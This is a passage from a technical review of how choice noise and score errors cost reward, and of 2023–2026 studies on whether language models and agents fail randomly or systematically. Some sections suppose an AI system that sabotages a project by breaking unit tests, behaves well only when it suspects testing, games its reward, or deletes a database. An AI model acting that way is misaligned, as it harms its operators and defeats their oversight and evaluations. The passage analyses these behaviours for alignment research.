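As the temperature T falls, the bound on lost reward shrinks in proportion to T, while the actual loss shrinks exponentially. But an operator who does not know the gap between the actions' values cannot count on the exponential decrease. With two actions, the loss is largest, at about 0.28T, when the gap is about 1.28T, because mistakes lose less reward at smaller gaps and happen less often at larger ones.

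The expected loss from random choice also grows with the number of inferior actions. If each inferior action is worse than the best one by 1 and the temperature is 0.1, the loss rises from 0.000045 with one inferior action to 0.043 with a thousand. Each inferior action is still very unlikely to be chosen, but their probabilities add up.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the exponential fall carries over to sequences of decisions. Earlier results guaranteed only a cost proportional to temperature. They studied the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, with the temperature setting the size of the penalty. When the reference is an even draw, this amounts to a bonus for entropy. The policy is a softmax over action values that allow for its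 own later randomness. For temperatures up to 1, their upper bound has the form:

cost ≤ C · (1/T)ᶜ · exp(−Δ/T)

Δ is the smallest gap in long-run value between the best action and an inferior one, over all states. C and c depend on the problem but not on the temperature. A lower bound has the same exponential factor, so Δ determines the exponential rate.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma to show that the return lost to randomness is at most a constant times the probability of taking an inferior action. As the policy cools, the logarithm of an action's probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. At low temperatures, an inferior action has a disadvantage close to its true gap, so its probability shrinks exponentially. If several actions tie for best, the policy keeps choosing among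 them at random, but this choice noise does not reduce the return.

The exponential rate may not help at the temperatures operators use. The power c grows with the length of the sequence. With a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before), two actions per state and Δ equal to 1, c is about 69, and the exponential factor in the upper bound outweighs the power of 1/T only at temperatures below about 0.0024. The older bound is weaker as the temperature approaches zero but holds at any temperature.

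### Variance and the effect of cooling

The cost of raising the temperature has an exact formula. Let β be the precision, 1/T, and let m be the policy's average value. When β increases slightly, the probability of action a changes at the rate π(a)(v(a) − m). Multiplying by v(a) and adding over the actions gives the rate at which the average value rises, Σ π(a) v(a)² − m². That is the variance of the values of the chosen actions. The value lost by raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ is therefore:

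∫ Var(v) dβ, from β = 1/T₂ to β = 1/T₁

For two actions whose values differ by 1, the variance is 0.105 at temperature 0.5 and 0.000045 at temperature 0.1. The area under the curve between these points is 0.119, which matches the difference between the costs in the table. Lowering a policy's temperature brings little benefit once its choices no longer vary in value, even if it still varies among equally good actions.

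When the scores are wrong, the same calculation gives the covariance between score and true value instead of the variance. This covariance can be negative, which is how noise can help. The reminder system from the earlier example was worth 8.238 at temperature 0.5 and 8 with the noise switched off. The covariance at temperature 0.5 is positive, at 0.205, so slight cooling would improve the system. The system's value peaks at about 8.30 near a temperature of 0.37, then falls with further cooling as the system settles on the wrong reminder. An operator who compared only temperature 0.5 with the noise-free version would conclude that the temperature should not change. An auditor can estimate the covariance from logged scores and results for learners in the same situation, without running the system at another temperature.

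Müller and Cayci's results imply a similar formula for sequences of choices. It uses the variance of the action values within each state, averaged over the states the policy visits. These action values assume that the policy itself makes the later choices.

### Learned reward models

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, add a separate term for learning error to the variance integral. A reward model is a network that predicts how good an output is, and developers use it to train language models. The deployed policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each output x by exp(r(x)/T), where r(x) is the predicted reward.

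To make the mathematics tractable, they assume that the inputs are random vectors and that the true reward depends on only one hidden direction in them, hence the name single-index model. The network learns this direction first and then fits the shape of the reward along it. They compare the deployed policy with a target policy that uses the true reward at a temperature of its own, and split the difference in value into three terms:

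value gap = temperature term + truncation term + learning term

The temperature term is the true reward's variance, integrated between the two temperatures. The truncation term comes from excluding extreme inputs to keep the analysis tractable. The learning term compares the true and learned rewards at the deployment temperature.

This corresponds to correcting the scores before removing the noise. In the reminder system, that order gave a noise cost of 0.998 instead of −0.238. The temperature term therefore does not predict the effect of cooling the policy while keeping its learned scores. The term can also be negative, because the target policy is itself random. The researchers chose a random target because the desired behaviour in open-ended generation is rarely a single best output.

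The temperature term shrinks more slowly here than in Müller and Cayci's setting, where the list of actions is finite and there is a gap between the best action and the next best. With a smooth reward, there are outputs whose rewards are arbitrarily close to the peak, and a random policy keeps choosing among them. For an ordinary rounded peak, the variance at low temperature is about T²/2, so the integral is half the difference between the two temperatures. Cooling from 0.1 to 0.05 would gain about 0.025 if the rewards were correct.

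Higuchi and colleagues' bound on the learning term grows as the temperature T falls. It multiplies the reward model's average prediction error by 1/T and by a factor that measures how well the training data cover the outputs the policy is most likely to produce. They therefore recommend choosing, from the temperatures that keep this bound acceptable, the one closest to the target, after allowing for the loss from truncation.

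### The cost of wrong scores

A stronger assumption about the errors leads to a simpler bound. Suppose the scores are in the same units as the values and no score is wrong by more than e. The greedy version picks an action b whose score is at least as high as that of the best action, a*. The true value of b is at least its score minus e, and the score of a* is at least its true value minus e. Hence:

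v(b) ≥ v(a*) − 2e

The loss can reach 2e if the error lowers one score and raises the other. If reminders A and B are worth 10 and 8 lessons but the system predicts 8.9 and 9.1, each prediction is off by 1.1. Choosing B loses 2 lessons, just under the limit of 2.2. If the scores are instead within e of Q in every state, the lemma limits the greedy version's regret to 2e per decision, or 2eH over H decisions.

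If every score is within e of its true value, a softmax policy loses at most 2e + T log n per decision, where T is the temperature and n is the number of options. Unlike Higuchi and colleagues' bound on the learning term, this bound does not grow as the temperature falls, because e limits the largest error. Their bound uses an average error, which can be small even if the model greatly overrates a few unusual outputs, and the policy is more likely to concentrate on those outputs at a lower temperature.

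Like temperature, errors in scores do most harm when the gap between two actions' values is intermediate. Fox and colleagues point out that errors are unlikely to reverse the ranking when the gap is large, and that confusing two nearly equal actions loses little. Suppose the two scores have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy choice then loses 0.047 on average when the gap is 0.1, 0.24 when it is 1, and 0.009 when it is 4. These are averages over possible training runs, not the loss of any one trained policy.

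When a task involves several decisions, an error in one state can spread to others. Many learning methods score an action partly by the highest score available in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which economists call the winner's curse, so a poor action may look good because it leads to a state with an inflated score. Fox and colleagues replace the maximum with a softmax average during early learning and raise the precision as data accumulate. An even average underestimates the next state's value and the maximum overestimates it, so some precision in between removes the bias. They prove that this precision exists but not how to find it, and in their experiments they raised the precision in proportion to time. Here randomness in the learning rule reduces systematic error, and the finished policy can still be greedy.

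### Errors from a fixed set of records

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) studied programs that learn from existing records, such as health records, and cannot try anything new. They split regret into three sources. For a single decision, the error of an estimate is the action's true value minus its estimated value.

- Spurious correlation is minus the average error on the actions the learned policy takes. It is positive when the policy favours actions that the data overrate.
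- Intrinsic uncertainty is the error on the best policy's action. It is positive when the data underrate that action.
- Optimisation error is the estimated value of the best policy minus the estimated value of the learned one.

For sequences, the formula sums spurious correlation over the states that the learned policy visits, and the other terms over the states that the best policy visits. The optimisation error cannot be positive for a greedy policy, because that policy always chooses an action with the highest estimated value.

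The optimisation error is different from the noise cost, although the two sound similar. Suppose reminders A, B and C are actually worth 10, 8 and 0 lessons, but the data give estimates of 7, 9 and 0. One policy always sends B. Another sends A 26% of the time, B 70% and C 4%.

| Source | Always B | Noisy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 3.00 | 3.00 |
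| Optimisation error | −2.00 | −1.12 |
| Regret | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Switching off the noise lowers the optimisation error by 0.88 but raises regret by 0.20, because the policy then chooses the overrated reminder every time. The optimisation error is calculated from the same faulty estimates that the policy used, so an auditor should not report it as the regret caused by randomness. The three terms are also not shares of the total regret. If all the actions had the same true value, regret would be zero whatever the policy did, but the greedy policy could still have a large spurious correlation, which the other terms would cancel.

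The "spurious correlation" term is named for the correlation, across possible data sets, between the policy's choices and the errors in the estimates. If the two were unrelated, the term would average zero. But a greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate, and high estimates are often high by chance. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has an estimate of 0.5 from 100 trials, while another is worth nothing but scored 1.2 in its only trial. If single results have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.1 and 1. The greedy policy picks the second action and loses 0.5.

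Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty from each estimate, large enough to cover its likely error. With a penalty of two standard errors, the estimates become 0.3 and −0.8, and the policy picks the better action. They prove that if the penalties cover the actual errors, the regret is at most twice the total penalty on the best policy's actions, or 0.4 in this example. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the 2e bound, but errors on actions that the best policy would never take no longer matter. The remaining loss depends on how well the records cover the best policy's choices. For a standard class of problems, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with the same data.

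### Noise during training

Randomness during training can leave a policy with no choice noise but a permanent systematic error. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a single repeated decision. Natural policy gradient, a common training method, adds a multiple of each action's reward to that action's score at every step. If the scores start equal and the program knows all the rewards, the scores after t steps are proportional to t times the rewards. Training therefore acts like lowering the temperature of a policy with correct scores, and regret falls exponentially.

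In practice, the program usually has only the reward of the action it just took. It can correct for this by dividing the reward by the action's probability, which makes the update right on average. But an inferior action that happens to come up early gets a higher score, so the program takes it more often and raises its score again. Mei and colleagues prove that each inferior action has a positive probability of becoming the only one the policy takes. This can happen even though the rewards in their model are exact and the only randomness is in the program's choices. Ordinary softmax policy gradient, a slower training method, does approach the best action in the same setting. Mei and colleagues also prove that, without outside information about which action is best, no method can both be certain to find it and reduce regret faster than at a rate of 1/t.

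### When some randomness is part of the objective

So far, regret has counted only reward. Many reinforcement learning methods instead maximise a regularised objective:

average reward − T × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). If the reference is an even draw, the penalty rewards entropy. When developers fine-tune a language model, the reference is normally the model as it was before fine-tuning. The best policy under this objective is:

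π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(v(a)/T) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for v(a) in the objective shows that any policy π scores T log Z − T × KL(π ‖ π*). The best policy scores T log Z, so the regularised regret is:

T × KL(π ‖ π*)

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the version for sequences, which sums the divergences over the states that the evaluated policy visits. Regularised regret is zero only if the policy ranks the actions correctly and has the right amount of randomness. The table compares the two kinds of regret for two actions whose values differ by 1, with a temperature of 0.5 and a uniform reference policy.

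| Policy | Plain regret | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax at temperature 0.5 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Always the better action | 0 | 0.063 |
| Even draw | 0.500 | 0.217 |

Removing the noise from the softmax policy improves it by the plain measure and worsens it by the regularised one. Which measure to use depends on why the penalty is there. If the people responsible want varied outputs, or want a language model to stay close to its earlier behaviour, the penalty belongs in the intended objective. If engineers added it only to encourage exploration or stabilise training, an auditor should leave it out when measuring regret.

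The regularised problem is also easier to learn. Once the errors in the scores are smaller than the temperature T, regularised regret grows with the square of the error. In the two-action example, overestimating the gap by 0.1 gives a regularised regret of about 0.0009, and overestimating it by 0.2 gives about 0.0034. Liu proves that, over a wide range of accuracies, the number of samples needed for a regularised regret of ε is proportional to 1/(ε · max(ε, T)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Without regularisation, it is proportional to 1/ε². For an ε of 0.01 and a temperature of 1, the regularised problem needs roughly a hundredth as many samples.

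This does not make it possible to find the best unregularized policy with fewer samples. With a uniform policy as the reference, the regularized and unregularized optima can differ in value by up to the temperature times the effective number of steps times log n. Reducing that difference to ε requires a temperature so low that the number of samples is again proportional to 1/ε².

A high temperature can also make a poor policy look good. At temperature 10, the even draw in the two-action example still has a plain regret of 0.5, but its regularised regret is only 0.012 because the best regularised policy is also close to an even draw.

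## Bias and variance in language model failures, 2023 to 2026

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently, so that even a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because people, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, pursue inconsistent goals and often undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If so, advanced AI would fail mostly through something like choice noise, and its failures would resemble industrial accidents. Developers would also notice such failures early, whereas a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with people's interests.

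No accepted measure of intelligence or coherence covers both animals and companies, so Sohl-Dickstein relied on the judgement of 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked them all by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

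The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The raters may have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people can't explain. Incoherence also doesn't always make an agent less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the share that the agent applies coherently. If total capability doubles while that share falls from 60% to 40%, effective capability still rises by a third. The raters placed the US Congress among the least coherent organisations. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, argues that Congress would still pursue useful intermediate aims, such as gaining more resources, if it had the power to achieve almost anything.

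### How the 2026 study measured incoherence

In 2026, Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured language models instead of using the rankings. They used error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to total error, which is 0 if a model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its average answer is right and all its errors are variations around that average. They mainly studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

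| Task | Repetitions | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (57 subjects), both multiple choice | At least 30 samples per question | Split of log loss into bias and variance |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 repairs to real software | 30 runs per repair | Pass/fail split for each unit test |
| Questions about AI safety, multiple choice | 30 samples per question | Bias and variance relative to the answer labelled as safe |
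| The same questions with open answers | 30 samples per question | Spread of the answers' embeddings |
| Synthetic optimiser | 4,096 starting points | Squared distance from the optimum |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so answers with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The spread of the embeddings measures variation without requiring a correct answer, so it cannot measure bias or error-incoherence, which do require one.

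For the multiple-choice exams, the researchers took 30 samples per question, three with each of ten sets of worked examples. They asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models for a probability for each option, so that an unsure model could give consistent probabilities instead of guessing a different letter each time. Asking for a single letter gave qualitatively the same results. To check that 30 samples were enough, they took 100 from o3-mini for each GPQA question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The averages over the whole exam stabilized at around 30 samples, but the estimates for individual questions did not necessarily stabilize by then.

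In the software task, the model worked at a command line for up to an hour or 250 messages. If it ran out of time or messages, the researchers scored every test as if the model had changed nothing. A run that nearly finished a repair could therefore get the same score as one that never started.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues report that error-incoherence rises as models reason or act for longer, and they call this their most robust finding. When they sorted the exam questions by how long a model reasoned about them, accuracy fell with length. Bias and variance both rose, but variance rose faster, so error-incoherence rose. It also increased with the number of actions in the software task and the number of steps in the synthetic one. On the open safety questions, answers varied more when models reasoned longer, with a few exceptions.

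Models reason for longer about harder questions, and people make more careless mistakes on hard tasks, so difficulty could explain both longer reasoning and higher error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, the researchers divided the samples for each GPQA question at the median length. The longer and shorter halves had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Runs with more actions differed from runs with fewer actions on the same software repair in the same way.

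This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. On some questions, a short argument can support only one plausible answer, while a long one can support several. Longer samples would then vary more whichever model wrote them. Alternatively, uncertainty about the answer may lead a model both to reason for longer and to change its answer more often.

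Reasoning budgets, which let an operator ask for more or less reasoning, provide better evidence about cause. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning does not seem to make errors less consistent in general. It is safer to conclude that unusually long reasoning on a question is a warning sign about that answer. Cutting the budget to make errors more consistent would be a mistake.

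Human difficulty labels for GPQA questions poorly predicted how long models reasoned. But different models tended to reason longer about the same questions, so reasoning length probably reflects something about the questions that the labels don't capture.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The researchers compared models of different sizes within the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They sorted the MMLU questions into five groups by how long a reference model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

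Suppose a small model has 100 units of bias and 100 units of variance on each of two groups of questions, one easy and one hard. A larger model halves the bias on both groups, but cuts the variance to 25 on the easy questions and only to 80 on the hard ones. Error-incoherence then falls from 50% to 33% on the easy questions and rises from 50% to 62% on the hard ones, even though total error on the hard questions falls from 200 units to 130.

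The trend is noisy. Gemma 3 also became slightly more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, and less so in the other four groups. Llama 3 did not follow the pattern on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. This is a fair reading and a weaker claim than the 2023 conjecture.

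More seriously, the ratio can rise simply because a model improves. Critics pointed out that a system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, although it almost never fails. The researchers reply that they want to know what kinds of errors remain, not how many. That is a reasonable aim, but the ratio is hard to interpret when the mix of tasks a model fails is also changing.

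On a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so it rises with accuracy. With several tests, it can rise or fall as the model steadily improves. Suppose a model always passes four of ten tests, and its developers gradually improve its results on the other six.

| Success rate on tests 5–7 | Success rate on tests 8–10 | Expected failures | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
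| 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 4.5 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 90% | 0% | 3.3 | 0.27 | 8% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.27 | 90% |

In the last step, the model's behaviour on tests 5–7 does not change. Error-incoherence rises from 8% to 90% because the model stops failing the three tests it used to fail every time.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a sharper version of this problem in the multiple-choice scores. When each sample is a single letter, the log-loss method attributes all the error on a question to variance if the most common answer is right, even if the model rarely gives a different one. They made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code. The last column shows what squared error would give for the same answers.

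| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Log-loss version | Squared-error version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each gives the same answer eight times out of nine. But the one that is usually right scores 1.000 and the one that is usually wrong scores 0.125. Squared error makes the last two rows look more sensible, but it still scores the first two differently because their accuracy differs. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with both measures, but this therefore offers limited reassurance.

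Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the models' answers from the original study. Three do not depend on which answer is correct: the entropy of the answers, the chance that two samples disagree, and the share of samples that differ from the most common answer. The fourth is how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, including Llama 3.

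A weakness of these alternatives is that they also tend to fall as accuracy rises, because a model that gets every question right has no disagreement between samples. Together, the two analyses suggest that larger models change their answers less often, but that these changes can account for a larger share of their remaining errors. The first finding counts against the idea that models become less consistent overall as they grow.

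The accuracy problem is less serious for the finding about length. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, yet error-incoherence rose, whereas on any single pass/fail test a fall in accuracy would lower it. Accuracy was also similar in the two halves of each question's samples. The Anthropic and OpenAI models reported probabilities in the main analysis, so the fault that arises with single-letter answers does not fully apply to them.

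### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect incoherence. A language model produces a long sequence of steps, and very few of the possible rules for producing such sequences would consistently move towards a fixed goal. Random deviations also tend to build up over a sequence unless something corrects them. Critics of the first argument replied that very few rules produce grammatical English either, yet training finds them easily. Hägele and colleagues agree that training can produce such rare properties, but they doubt that models learn to pursue a goal reliably before they learn the right goal.

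They tested this in a setting where both the goal and the right method were known. The goal was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A sets the shape of the bowl, which was about 50 times steeper in one direction than in another. A hand-written program moved downhill in small steps. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each step as a string of digits. They then ran each model on its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

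Larger models followed the correct path for longer. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so the larger models had higher error-incoherence. Some smaller models stalled when they could no longer follow the path, which limited their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. Critics replied that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a wrong goal. This is a good objection, because stalling far from the lowest point is not evidence that a model had a different objective.

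The variance in this experiment also differs from choice noise because it comes from differences between starting points. The models ran at temperature zero, so a model that starts twice from the same place follows the same path. Suppose the lowest point is at 0, and a model stops at −2 whenever it starts on the left and at 2 whenever it starts on the right. If it starts equally often on each side, its average final position is correct and its error-incoherence is 100%. But running it again from the same start would produce the same error. In the terms used here, all of its regret is systematic error that varies from one situation to another.

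### Averaging several attempts

Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, the most direct remedy for variance. They took 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question, grouped them into ensembles and averaged the probabilities within each ensemble. They measured the remaining variance by comparing ten ensembles of the same size, with no samples in common. For ensembles of up to 32 samples, variance was inversely proportional to ensemble size, as expected from theory. Under squared error, bias did not change.

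If the squared bias is 0.10 and the variance of single answers is 0.15, averaging five samples reduces the variance to 0.03. Total error then falls from 0.25 to 0.13, and error-incoherence falls from 60% to 23%. With 32 samples, total error is still about 0.105, and almost all of it is bias.

Averaging probabilities is safer than voting. As the earlier case-file example showed, a majority vote can make a system always wrong on cases that it usually gets wrong. The relevant condition for a large vote appears in Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, who call it the truth margin:

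Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a correct answer and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. When Δ is positive, more votes make the correct answer more likely to win. When it is negative, more votes make it less likely. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half of its wrong answers agree, Δ is 0.10 and voting helps. If 80% of them agree, Δ is −0.08 and voting does harm.

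Drawing more samples from the same model does not change the sign of the margin, but adding answers from other models can. Shen and Yao consulted three other models whenever a model's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final answer. This raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B from 59% to 66% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts.

Ensembles are less useful when a model acts instead of answering questions. An operator can average ten estimates of a probability but can't average ten attempts to delete a file, because the first attempt changes the situation. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce variance as ensembling does, but they did not test this in tasks with irreversible actions.

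### Two sources of bias

In all these experiments, the researchers thought the training objective was close enough to the intended one. For cases where it isn't, they divide bias into two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

The first part of the bias arises when a model fails to learn what its training rewards, and the second when the training rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the true cost of a repair is 100, and a model trained on old invoices that put the cost at 90 gives an average estimate of 87. The total bias is −13, of which −3 comes from failing to match the invoices and −10 from the invoices themselves.

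The two parts add up only before squaring, and they can partly cancel. If the average estimate were 93, the bias would be 3 − 10 = −7, and training the model to match the invoices exactly would increase the size of the bias from 7 to 10. Better learning can therefore make a system worse when its training objective is wrong, just as removing choice noise can make it worse when its scores are wrong.

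Hägele and colleagues expect variance and the first part of bias to approach zero as models become more capable. The second part would remain, because a more capable model does not correct a badly chosen objective. They therefore recommend more research on goal misspecification and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The recommendation is sensible but rests mainly on this argument. The researchers believed their tasks had no important misspecification, so the results cannot show how large the second part is in practice.

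### Consistent errors and consistent goals

The study's title is about how misalignment changes with intelligence, but a system with no goal can have low error-incoherence. A broken program that answers "B" to every question has an error-incoherence of zero because its answers never vary. A system with a harmful goal can also have high error-incoherence. Suppose an agent sabotages a project by breaking one of its ten unit tests, chosen at random, in each run. Each test passes 90% of the time, so error-incoherence is 90%, even though the agent follows the same plan in every run.

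The best reply is that these examples provide little evidence about highly capable systems in ordinary tasks. A capable system with a wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal and would have no reason to choose another, so its failures should be consistent. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against a single wrong goal. One of the researchers pointed out that a deceptive system fits their framework, because its failures would reliably lead to an outcome its owners did not want.

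High variance supports a modest inference, but only about the situations the researchers tested. A system that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested adds neither bias nor variance to the results. A capable system also has good reasons to vary its behaviour in games and when committing sabotage.

Another objection is that incoherence should disappear because AI companies are working hard to keep models on course during long tasks. The researchers answer that companies mostly train models to make fewer errors of any kind, which doesn't determine how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. Both could be right, since a model may complete far more long tasks and still fail unpredictably on the rest.

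The study's wording made some of this confusion more likely. In their conference abstract, Hägele and colleagues call the measure "incoherence", a word that could also mean making many errors or contradicting oneself within one answer. After criticism, they renamed it "error-incoherence" and explained that it measures only the share of error that comes from variance between attempts.

Even under the narrower name, the measure may combine failures that need different remedies. For example, an agent may delete a database because it lost track of a warning it read hours earlier, because it never looked for the warning, or because it considered the warning and gave it too little weight. One critic proposed repeating the warning just before the decision, which should prevent only the first failure, and giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information, which should prevent the second.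 Failures that persisted would probably come from the agent's priorities. The critic expected lost information to explain most of the incoherence in long tasks but had not run the test. Hägele and colleagues agree that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem.

### Evidence from later studies

Graham and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with a different method. They argue that a coherent model may give varying answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. Each model answered every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from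 two different groups at once.

They measured incoherence as the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible, 0.20 if one contradicts the other 19, and 0.69 if they split ten to ten. The 16 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Models with extra training on a narrow set of bad examples did much worse. One trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 and gave five incompatible identities when the researchers asked it 20 times to describe itself. It also became worse at school mathematics, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability, but other narrowly trained models became less coherent without any such loss. For two models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal consistency.

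The low scores of the general-purpose models are good evidence that these models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. The scores do not show that the models answer correctly, because a model that gave the same bad advice 20 times would score zero. They also do not test the finding about long reasoning, because the questions were short and Graham and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to low for the models that offered it.

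On very easy problems, the errors that remain after a majority vote seem to be mostly systematic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. They counted a version as a failure only if the majority of a model's answers was wrong. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In other problems, a single value accounted for 86% of a Qwen model's failures and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's.

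Those percentages leave out most random slips, because a majority vote removes them, so they do not measure what share of all errors is systematic. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of votes, the remaining failures became even more concentrated. Their result fits the finding by Hägele and colleagues that larger models' errors become more systematic on easy questions. It also shows that a model with a failure rate well below 0.1% can still reliably fail on a few inputs.

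Shen and Yao's results on harder questions are more of a challenge to the hot mess theory. They took 20 samples per question from MMLU-Pro and GPQA and examined the questions on which the majority was wrong. The wrong answers mostly fell on a single option, more so in larger models and reasoning models. Some concentration is inevitable, because a wrong majority requires many samples to agree on the same wrong answer. The comparison between models is more informative, since they selected questions the same way for each model.

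The two findings can both be true. The hardest group in the earlier study includes questions that a model usually gets right, and its occasional errors on these count mostly as variance. Shen and Yao looked only at questions where the model usually settles on a wrong answer. A larger model might settle on a wrong answer to fewer questions and make more consistent errors on those, while variance on the other questions makes up a larger share of its total error.

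They also compared models' immediate answers with their answers after reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 62% of cases on MuSR, a set of story-based puzzles, and in 26% on MMLU-Pro. For a much larger Qwen model, the figures were 59% and 32%. So reasoning often preserves an existing mistake, even if unusually long reasoning is a sign that the answer may change on the next attempt. None of these three later studies used models from 2026 to repeat the comparison of long and short reasoning on the same question.

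## Repeated runs of AI agents, 2026

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files or click buttons. It may take a hundred steps before a test checks whether it has completed its task. Developers often run each task once and report the share of tasks that passed, but a single run can't show whether a failure would happen again. In 2026, several groups gave agents the same tasks repeatedly to find out.

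### Always, sometimes and never solved

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. An agent that solves a task in some runs can do it, but something that varies between runs determines whether it succeeds. If it fails in every run, the cause is more likely to be constant, such as a missing skill, a wrong goal, an instruction it misreads the same way each time, or a faulty test. Success in every run suggests that the agent is able and reliable, at least by the standard of the test.

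The proportions of systematic error and choice noise vary a great deal between studies. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 cases: 16 programming scenarios, each with a relaxed and an irritable simulated user. For *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 professional tasks five times each. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed three runs by each of 22 models on 108 tasks that involve calendars, spreadsheets and other software. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks.

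| Source | Runs per task | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podivilov and colleagues | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | 5 | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Lee | 3 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 65% |

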